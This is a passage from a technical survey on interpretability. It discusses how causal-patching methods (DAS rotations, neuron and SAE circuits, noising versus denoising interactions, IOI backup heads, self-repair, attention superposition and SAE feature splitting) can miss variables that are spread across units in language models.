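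Wu and colleagues applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if an item's price fell between two amounts, which it did correctly 85% of the time. Two hypotheses reached an IIA at least that high. One had a variable for whether the price exceeds the lower bound, and the other added a variable for whether it is below the upper bound. Hypotheses based on the midpoint of the range, or on the range as a whole, peaked at about 0.72, against roughly 0.60 for a random rotation. DAS therefore doesn't fit every hypothesis equally well. Wu and colleagues didn't patch individual neurons for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that patching neurons would have failed.

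A trained search can also raise the IIA even when the network has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could do this on a network with random weights once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

### When a rotation isn't enough

DAS assumes that the variables lie at right angles to one another. Suppose instead that $h = Va + Wb$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors 60° apart. Swapping the component of $h$ along $a$ leaves $W$ unchanged but gives $V' + \tfrac12(W'-W)$ in place of $V'$. Swapping the component at right angles to $b$ transfers $V$ perfectly but changes $W$ by $-\tfrac12(V'-V)$. No rotation avoids both errors, but a general invertible matrix can, because the researcher can use it to convert $h$ into the pair $(V, W)$, replace $V$ alone, and convert back. An ordinary DAS run would still score 100% here if the output depended only on $V$.

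Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) turned this progression into a test in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They transform a representation with a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. They choose $Q$ from one of three families: permutations, which only reorder neurons; orthogonal matrices, which can also rotate the representation; and invertible matrices, which can also stretch and skew it, within a limit. Each family includes the one before it, so the strictest family that succeeds indicates how the network arranges the two tasks.

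To decide whether a division succeeds, they borrow the double dissociation from neuroscience, where damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. They set each part to zero while the network runs and measure the loss of accuracy on both tasks. Their index is

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\big),$$

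where $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is a task's loss when its own part is removed, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ its loss when the other task's part is removed. In an invented case, removing each task's own part costs A 60 points and B 50, while removing the other's costs them 20 and 10. The index is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Saha and colleagues applied this to recurrent networks of 256 neurons, each trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They compared responding in the direction opposite a stimulus with reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, two tasks that share no computation. Some networks used softplus, a smooth function that never goes below zero, and others used tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1.

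| How the network was divided | Softplus | Tanh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons, ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Neurons, chosen by training | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other, so removing neurons was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh networks only 30% did, and a researcher who looked only at neurons would have concluded that the tasks shared all their mechanisms.

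A looser family of maps can always match a stricter one in principle, and training also favours the looser maps because it starts them from the stricter ones and keeps the best version it finds. The order of the tanh scores is therefore unsurprising, and the evidence is the size of the jump from 0.08 to 0.37. Flexibility alone doesn't seem to explain the jump, since even the best linear map scored no more than 0.052 on pairs of tasks that do share computation. An index of 0.37 is still far from a clean separation, and removing a part shows that a task depends on it but doesn't identify any variable inside it.

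Rotation also failed in a second experiment. The network received images of coloured moving dots and a cue indicating whether to judge colour or motion. Neurons and rotations both scored near zero at every size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions. A linear map with 15 dimensions for each judgement scored 0.28. Removing its motion part cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%. Random maps with the same amount of stretching and maps that Saha and colleagues trained on shuffled answers both scored almost zero.

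They also used regression to find the single directions that best predicted motion and colour. These directions predicted well and were almost at right angles to each other, but removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Saha and colleagues' results on pretrained vision and language models lack this kind of check because they didn't remove anything in those experiments. They trained maps to separate an image's content from its style, or a sentence's syntax from its meaning, then checked whether an item's nearest neighbours in each part shared the right property. In one vision model, the style part gave 1.1 times as many style matches as the content part when the map was a permutation, 7.2 times as many when it was a rotation and 16.1 times as many when it was a linear map. This shows how the model arranges the information, but not that it uses the two parts separately.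 They name behavioural tests as a natural next step.

The strength of the evidence from a successful map depends on controls like theirs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) observes that DAS treats a low-loss map as sufficient evidence for the hypothesis, a standard that becomes easier to meet as the maps become more flexible.

### Which numbers count as neurons

Variables are more likely to line up with the hidden neurons of an MLP than with the coordinates of the residual stream, although researchers call both "neurons". An MLP applies its non-linear function to each hidden neuron separately. ReLU, for example, turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating them by 45° before ReLU and back afterwards can give (1, −1) instead, so the choice of coordinates affects what the network computes. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture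 encourages features to line up with them.

The residual stream has no such step. Heads and MLPs read from it and write to it almost entirely through matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs. In theory, its coordinates should therefore be no more meaningful than random directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that this is false in practice, and tentatively attribute the discrepancy to Adam, a training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains how Adam differs from plain gradient descent with a thought experiment. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and then undoes the rotation, gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation,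 but Adam gives a different one.

Individual coordinates in the residual stream appear to match across models only slightly better than random directions do. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the residual streams of 12 language models. For each coordinate in one model, they found the coordinate in another that correlated with it most closely, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27, and fell to 0.25 when they rotated the coordinates at random. The drop appeared in every pair of models. A rotation trained to maximise the match produced far closer matches, both between models and with linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical. These correlations don't show what the models use, but they suggest that someone who searches the residual stream one coordinate at a time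 should expect most variables to lie at an angle. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes a compatible theoretical prediction, that there are privileged axes inside the MLP and attention branches but not in the residual stream, where tests on single coordinates would miss them.

Studies that trace circuits had generally found that SAE features gave much smaller circuits than neurons did, which counted against neurons. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the "neurons" in those comparisons were coordinates of the MLP's output. An MLP produces that output by multiplying its hidden activations by the down-projection matrix, which maps them back to the width of the residual stream. Each hidden neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector that can have non-zero entries at nearly every coordinate, so a signal from a few hidden neurons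 may be spread over thousands of output coordinates.

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with the hidden neurons, on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored every unit by an estimate of its effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms, and took the highest-scoring units as the circuit $C$. They then set everything outside the circuit to its average value and computed

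$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1, and when one averages the circuit itself and leaves the rest alone, the same ratio should be 0. For similar scores, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They also found this in two Gemma 2 models.

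Hidden neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE features at this stage because of how effects were estimated. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages the network's sensitivity to a unit over several steps between the source's value and the base's, and its estimates can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the non-linear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass. About 200 hidden neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores, matching the SAE features.

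Some of these neurons have recognisable roles. For instance, neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. Another task asks for the capital of the state that contains a given city. In most of 50 examples, scaling one neuron's activation could make the model answer with the state instead.

A circuit can be small even when no single neuron in it holds the variable. In the two-neuron example, $n_1$ and $n_2$ together form a perfectly faithful circuit, although neither carries $V$ by itself. Arora and colleagues show that agreement depends on few neurons, and Saha and colleagues show that a function can be separable even when no neuron is dedicated to it. Both findings can hold in the same network when the variable lies at an angle to the axes of a small set of neurons.

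The implications of earlier null results depend on what the researchers measured. Vig and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues patched coordinates of whole layer outputs, so we can infer little about hidden neurons from a weak effect there. Geiger and colleagues' second experiment has the same limitation, because its neurons were also coordinates of a layer's output. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and hypothesised two variables, one for negation and one for whether a word in the first sentence entails its replacement in the second. DAS reached a perfect IIA with 256 dimensions for each variable, while the closest assignment of whole neurons scored 0.51.

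| Experiment | What the neurons were | Measure | Neurons | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, word entailment and negation | Coordinates of a layer's output | IIA | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Equality of two pairs | Hidden neurons with ReLU | IIA | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Two unrelated tasks, tanh | Hidden neurons with tanh | DDI | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Two unrelated tasks, softplus | Hidden neurons with softplus | DDI | 0.59 | 0.73 |

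The BERT result might be different if the search covered hidden neurons instead of layer outputs. That can't explain the results for the equality network or the tanh networks, where each neuron passes through its own non-linear function. A privileged basis favors alignment between variables and neurons, but training doesn't always produce it. After a null result on layer outputs, it makes sense to repeat the search on the hidden neurons, which requires no training. If that also gives a null result, a trained rotation can test whether the variable lies at an angle to the neurons.

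## When the variable is spread over many heads or layers

A rotation can reveal a variable only at the site where the researcher applies it. If several heads or layers each carry the variable, a researcher can swap its value perfectly at one of them and see no change in the output, because the others still hold the old value.

### Three heads that carry the same value

Suppose three attention heads each write the subject's number $V$, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The model answers "are" if the three values sum to more than zero, and "is" otherwise. On a plural base, the sum is +3. Patching one head from a singular source lowers the sum to +1, so the model still answers "are". Patching any two heads lowers the sum to −1, and the answer becomes "is".

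Every test of a single head therefore finds no effect. On pairs that differ in $V$, each head has an IIA of 0%. Over independent pairs, each head's IIA is 50%, the same as for a head with no influence. Patching in the opposite direction also finds no effect, because restoring one head in a corrupted run still leaves two heads with the corrupted value. But patching any two heads together gives an IIA of 100%.

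A graded metric would show an effect for each head. Patching one head moves the sum from +3 to +1, a third of the distance to −3, so each head accounts for a third of the total effect. This is a good reason to measure the logit difference as well as the answer. But each head's share shrinks as the number of heads grows. With 31 heads, it takes 16 patches to change the answer, and each head accounts for about 3% of the total effect. A researcher who keeps only heads above 5% would discard all 31.

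### When noising and denoising disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, described earlier, can be reduced to two heads, A and B, which both output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The network outputs either the larger or the smaller of the two values, depending on the circuit.

| Output | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A | Interaction of A with the rest | Effect of noising both | Cross-interaction of A and B |
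| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger of the two | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | −1 |

The two interaction columns come from Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the output when the network runs on $a$ but unit $M$ takes its value from $a'$. Noising and denoising measure

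$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'),$$

which stand for the natural and the pure indirect effect. The interaction effect is the difference between them:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

It measures how far the unit's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is in its clean or its corrupted state. The total effect then has three parts,

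$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT},$$

where the pure direct effect, $\text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, is what one gains by restoring everything except the unit. When the output is the larger of the two values, PIE and PDE are both 1, and the interaction of −1 corrects for counting the same contribution twice.

For a group of units $C$, let $Y(C)$ be the output on the clean input after noising every unit in $C$. The group's effect is the sum of the single effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more units:

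$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T),$$

$$\text{xINT}(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R).$$

For two units this reduces to $\text{xINT}(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A,B) - Y(\varnothing)$, which is how much A's noising effect grows once B is noised. A positive value suggests that the units overlap in function. A negative value would be expected if they form a chain, since noising one link leaves little further effect from noising the other. In the table, xINT has the opposite sign to INT because INT subtracts A's effect with the rest corrupted from its effect with the rest clean.

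The three-head example shows why a study needs the group terms. Noising or denoising any one head has no effect, so each head's INT is zero, and a researcher who compared the two would find nothing unusual. If the answer "are" is scored as +1 and "is" as −1, the total effect is 2, and it comes entirely from the cross-interactions, which are +2 for each of the three pairs and −4 for the triple.

If we measure the sum instead of the answer, each head has an effect of 2 and every interaction is zero. Interactions therefore depend on the metric as well as the network. Part of the "synergy" that Vig and colleagues reported between neurons probably depends on the metric too.

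### Why interactions are normal in transformers

Every unit in a transformer writes to a residual stream that earlier layers and the other heads of the same layer also write to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these other routes the unit's bypass. Later layers receive only the sum and apply non-linear functions to it, so the effect of changing one part generally depends on the rest. For example, layer normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, so the same vector has less effect when the stream is already large.

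How large they are depends on three things. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the unit's output between the two inputs and $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. To see how this works in one dimension, let the metric be $z^2$ and let the unit and the bypass each raise $z$ by 1 from zero. Either change alone raises the metric by 1 and both together raise it by 4, so the interaction is 2, which is also the second derivative of $z^2$. The interaction vanishes if either change is zero, or if the two effects simply add.

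Prompts that differ only slightly should therefore produce small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking the heads of GPT-2 small twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and correlating the two rankings. For subject-verb agreement, where the inputs differ by one word, the correlation was 0.996. For the indirect-object task (IOI), it was 0.919 when they swapped names within the prompt and 0.509 when they replaced all the names with unrelated ones. With unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15.

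For grammatical number, then, noising and denoising give nearly the same ranking. This agreement doesn't show that a single head carries the number, because the two methods also agree perfectly in the example with three heads.

A search method that ranks single units well on a benchmark may do much worse on a trained model. Researchers often test these methods on small transformers compiled from known programs with Tracr, a tool that gives each variable its own subspace. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any unit in 99 of 129 such programs.

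### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied example of a spread-out variable is the answer to an IOI prompt. In the earlier prompt about Mary and John, the answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained the behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes:

- Three duplicate-token heads, two previous-token heads and four induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on its position.
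- Four S-inhibition heads use this information to turn the name movers' attention away from "John". (S stands for the subject.)
- Three name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name movers push the output the other way.
- Eight backup name movers matter more when the name movers are gone.

They found the backups by removing whole groups of heads, guided by a hypothesis about what those heads did. Most later studies rank heads one at a time.

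Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. The table gives some of their results in logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144, from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Class | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
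| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.82 (3) | +0.38 (10) | −0.44 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.48 (4) | +0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | +0.54 (5) | +0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

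Head 9.9, a name mover, ranks first by denoising but twelfth by noising. Head 9.6, another well-known name mover, ranks second by denoising but third from last by noising, so a researcher who only noised single heads would conclude that it harms the task.

Denoising also misses some heads. Restoring a name mover puts the answer, "Mary", directly into the residual stream. Restoring a duplicate-token head only puts back the information that a name was repeated, which has little effect on the later heads in a corrupted prompt with no repeated name. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them there, head 5.5 at rank 19. Subtracting the interaction from a noising score gives exactly the denoising score, so a researcher who corrects for interactions this way will miss a different set of heads.

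Choosing more similar prompts to keep interactions small doesn't solve this. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead, the rankings nearly agreed, but noising then left all four induction heads outside the top 26. The interaction had made those heads visible. It also matters which name is changed. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced only the second "John", then restored one head at a time and identified one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every technique they tried found all three.

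These are averages, and the effects vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect.

### Removing more heads can do less damage

The group effects are stranger, because noising more heads did less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the circuit's 26 heads together, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they noised all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The same pattern held on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result.

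The 118 heads outside the circuit must account for the difference. Noising them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised. These heads therefore push the model towards the correct name when the circuit works and towards the wrong one when it doesn't. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, which is larger in magnitude than the outside heads' own effect.

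This also makes faithfulness scores harder to interpret, because they depend on the effect of ablating everything outside the circuit, including every interaction among the heads there. A seemingly good score could result from helpful and harmful effects that cancel.

Smaller groups are easier to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each S-inhibition head with each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, and all 36 cross-interactions were negative, as one would expect of a chain. The harm done by the negative name movers also depends on S-inhibition. Without head 8.6, the effects of heads 10.7 and 11.10 roughly halved, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. Both the duplicate-token heads and the negative name movers have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with S-inhibition heads have opposite signs, a difference that could not have been found by scoring heads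 individually.

### Heads labelled as backups

Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads because each had a direct effect on the logit difference above a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed. Only four resembled name movers in what they attended to and copied. One would expect these four to be the true backups, with effects that grow when the name movers stop working.

But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four heads, 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02. The effect of the fourth, head 10.6, grew by 0.10. The largest changes were in two heads that behave differently from name movers. Head 10.2 went from +0.05 to +0.31, and head 11.2 went from −0.36, which hurts the task, to +0.24, which helps it. These two heads account for 0.86 of the total growth of about 1.06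 across all eight heads.

Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the output and replaced activations with averages, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues included effects through later heads and took values from a single corrupted prompt, so the labels may still be right for direct effects. But the results show that similar behaviour is poor evidence of redundancy, and that a negative INT is poor evidence of which units a head backs up.

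A backup can also go undetected when single units are noised or denoised. In an invented example, head A writes $a = v$, where $v$ is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. A later head, B, writes $b = \max(v - a, 0)$, which supplies whatever A leaves out, and the output is $a + b$. Since $b$ is 0 in both unpatched runs, patching B alone changes nothing in either direction. Noising A alone also changes nothing, because B then writes the missing 1. Only noising both heads lowers the output to 0. Denoising A would detect A, but patching B alone can't distinguish B from a head that always writes 0.

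Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove the general point. They show that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, the same output derivative and the same single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on those quantities can tell them apart. Their remedy is to remove the known main heads $S$ first, and then see how much each remaining head's effect grows:

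$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \text{ ablated, with } S \text{ removed}) - E(u \text{ ablated, with } S \text{ intact}),$$

where $E$ is the size of the resulting change in the output distribution.

In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the rise caused at least part of the recovery. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

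Their score also ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. To test whether any large enough disturbance would do the same, they removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and damage, and the figure dropped to 40%, worse than chance.

The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 test cases with four kinds of mechanism, the score agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The researcher must also already know the main heads to use the method. If the initial search missed them because they are redundant, as in the example with three equal heads, the researcher has no known heads to remove as the first step.

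### Does the network repair itself?

Researchers call this recovery self-repair, and early studies described it as a response triggered by damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have encouraged redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair of individual heads across several model families and sizes. The repair was imperfect, so ablating a redundant head should usually have some measurable effect on a graded metric.

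*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-repair mechanism that needs no trigger. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. Ablating the name movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads lower the score by less and the logit difference partly recovers. These two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair, and backup heads that work differently supplied much of the rest.

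Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works like this. They studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model they identified one or two neurons, the "core", that carried just over half of the total effect. They then set the core's activation to a series of values between the one it takes on a statement and the one it takes on that statement's opposite. At each value they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the correct answer. The results fell close to a straight line,

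$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is +1 in the clean run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 after an ordinary swap. A unit with negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens.

Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two others with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. If a unit switched on only after some threshold of damage, its contribution would instead have stayed flat and then risen. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach showed the same linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

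The test is limited because the new doses lay between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves would probably have predicted them too. The response also levels off beyond a full swap, and Ahmad and colleagues worked mainly on one task. Still, their account fits the IOI results well. For instance, head 10.7 goes from hurting the task to helping it (+0.27) when the name movers are removed.

Backups are still just as hard to find in the intact model, because their contribution there is $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$, which can be zero even when $\gamma_r$ is large. In the invented example, B's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as A's falls from 1 to 0. B doesn't switch on suddenly, but it still looks irrelevant until someone changes A. Detecting the slope requires measuring the same unit in at least two states of the rest of the network.

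Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that studies that ablate units by setting them to zero may disagree about the amount of self-repair simply because their interventions differ in strength. A swap with the opposite input always gives $\lambda = -1$, but setting a neuron to zero gives a different $\lambda$ for each prompt, often far outside the natural range.

### Attention superposition

Redundant heads each carry the whole variable. Heads can also share a single operation, so that none performs it alone. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that an attention layer performs more operations than it has heads. Under this hypothesis, the layer spreads some operations over several heads and fits several operations into one head, as in the polysemantic heads described earlier.

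He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to recover the individual operations. They trained a replacement for each attention layer with far more heads than the original, each of which can write in only one direction. At position $i$ the replacement outputs

$$\sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h, \qquad z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j).$$

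Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at an earlier or current position, $w_v^h$ is the direction that head $h$ reads, $A_{ij}^h$ is its attention weight and $w_o^h$ is the direction it writes. Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ contribute. Training minimises the difference between this output and that of the original layer. Pythia-160M is a small model with 12 heads per layer. Its replacement had about 6,000 heads per layer, of which 64 were active at each token.

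They then estimated how much each original head contributed to each learned unit, and counted how many heads it took to account for 90% of the unit. Their main text says that about 25% of units span several heads, but their appendix puts the share at about half:

| Original heads needed for 90% of the unit | Approximate share of units |
| --- | --- |
| One | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 |
| Three | 1/8 |
| More than three | 1/8 |

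The 25% figure may therefore include only units spread over three or more heads. Either way, searching one head at a time would split a substantial minority of these operations.

One learned unit predicts "you" when the current word was followed by "you" earlier in the text. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute to it almost equally. But when He and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to repeating earlier patterns in general, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and head 5.7 only 0.62. Patching just the top-ranked head to study "you" would probably move only about half the signal.

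He and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B is given the prompt "36+62=", three learned units carry information about the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. No unit represents the number by itself, and swapping one of them could produce a combination that matches no number.

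These estimates depend on the learned units being real parts of the model's computation. The replacement left about 11% of the original's variance unexplained in one set of tests. Groups of learned heads also shared the weights that determine where they attend, so they weren't fully independent. The attribution to original heads divides up their outputs without patching anything. The results make it likely that some operations span several heads, but the share could easily change with a different training procedure or a threshold other than 90%.

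One could also keep the original heads but score them in a way that accounts for their joint effects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, compute how the task's loss responds to small changes in all the weights of an attention layer, across many prompts and paraphrases. They extract the directions that recur and score each head by its share of them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the top ten heads were all documented ones. But the method still ranks single heads and analyses each layer separately, so it can't identify which heads work together across layers.

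### Windows of layers

A variable can also be spread over layers, and early researchers dealt with this by patching several layers at once. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added random noise to the subject's token vectors, then restored the clean MLP outputs in a window of neighbouring layers. Restoring them had the largest effect in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

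Zhang and Nanda checked how much of the peak came from using windows. They restored each MLP layer separately, added up the effects of the layers in each window, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the window jointly:

| Layers in the window | Peak of joint effect, relative to peak of summed effects |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. If the two peaks fall in the same place, a ratio of 1.75 means about 43% of the joint effect comes from interactions among the five layers. Some of this may reflect the metric, because these figures use the probability of the right answer, and several small increases in a logit can combine into a large increase in probability. But Zhang and Nanda also tried the logit difference, and across their settings joint patching typically raised the peak by at least 20%.

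They suggest two explanations. One is that when only one layer is restored, neighbouring layers can still write corrupted information back into the stream, which restoring the whole window prevents. The other is that several layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. In both cases the evidence supports a claim about the window, not about its middle layer. Using a window also makes the location less precise, because if one layer produced the whole effect, every five-layer window that included it would show the effect.

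The corruption method mattered at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another, such as the Colosseum, instead of adding noise, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

More recently, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions between layers directly in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Earlier work had described the first few MLPs as mostly a chain, in which each relies on the ones before it. In a pure chain every cross-interaction should be negative, and most were. But the cross-interaction was +0.22 between MLP1 and MLP2 and +0.13 between MLP2 and MLP3, so MLP2 seems to overlap in function with both neighbours. Ablating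 MLP1 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.37, and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.52. Ablating both lowered it by 1.11, about a quarter more than the two single effects combined.

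## When learned features divide the variable too finely

In the cases so far, the network itself spread a variable over several units. Even when the network represents a variable along a single direction, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split it into several features.

### How an SAE produces its features

Researchers usually train an SAE on activation vectors from hundreds of millions of tokens, all taken from one site in the network. For each vector $h$ it computes

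$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It turns $h$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and the function $\sigma$, such as ReLU, sets most of them to zero. The decoder then multiplies each active feature's activation by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to rebuild $h$. Training minimises

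$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that favours rebuilding $h$ from few active features. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. In both cases, the loss does not depend on what later layers do with $h$.

The researcher also chooses how many features the dictionary has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). The average number of features active on a token rose only from 35 to 44, so the average feature fired on about 4.6% of tokens in the smallest dictionary and 0.045% in the largest. GPT-2 was the same throughout, so this hundredfold difference in granularity came from the researchers' choice of dictionary size.

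A larger dictionary tends to divide variables more finely. Suppose a layer represents a noun's number (singular or plural) and its kind (animal, tool or person). Five features, one for each value, can describe every noun with two active at a time. Six features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours them once the dictionary is large enough to hold them. The plural direction remains as a component of "plural animal", "plural tool" and "plural person", but no single feature represents "plural".

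Researchers call it feature splitting when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a 2024 example in which a single "San Francisco" feature in a dictionary of one million features became two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million.

An SAE can split a feature even when the network has no finer detail to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on artificial data drawn from two clusters, in which a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalties. The same experimenters found that an SAE for GPT-2 small spread a binary variable from the IOI task, about the position of the names, over at least ten features. Each fired on a small set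 of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether these features have distinct causal roles.

### A cut-off that rejects every feature

Suppose a dictionary has four features for plural subjects, one each for animals, tools, people and places. The test sentences all have plural subjects, a quarter from each category, so exactly one of the four features is active on each sentence and supplies the whole plural signal. We scale the effect of removing that signal to 1.

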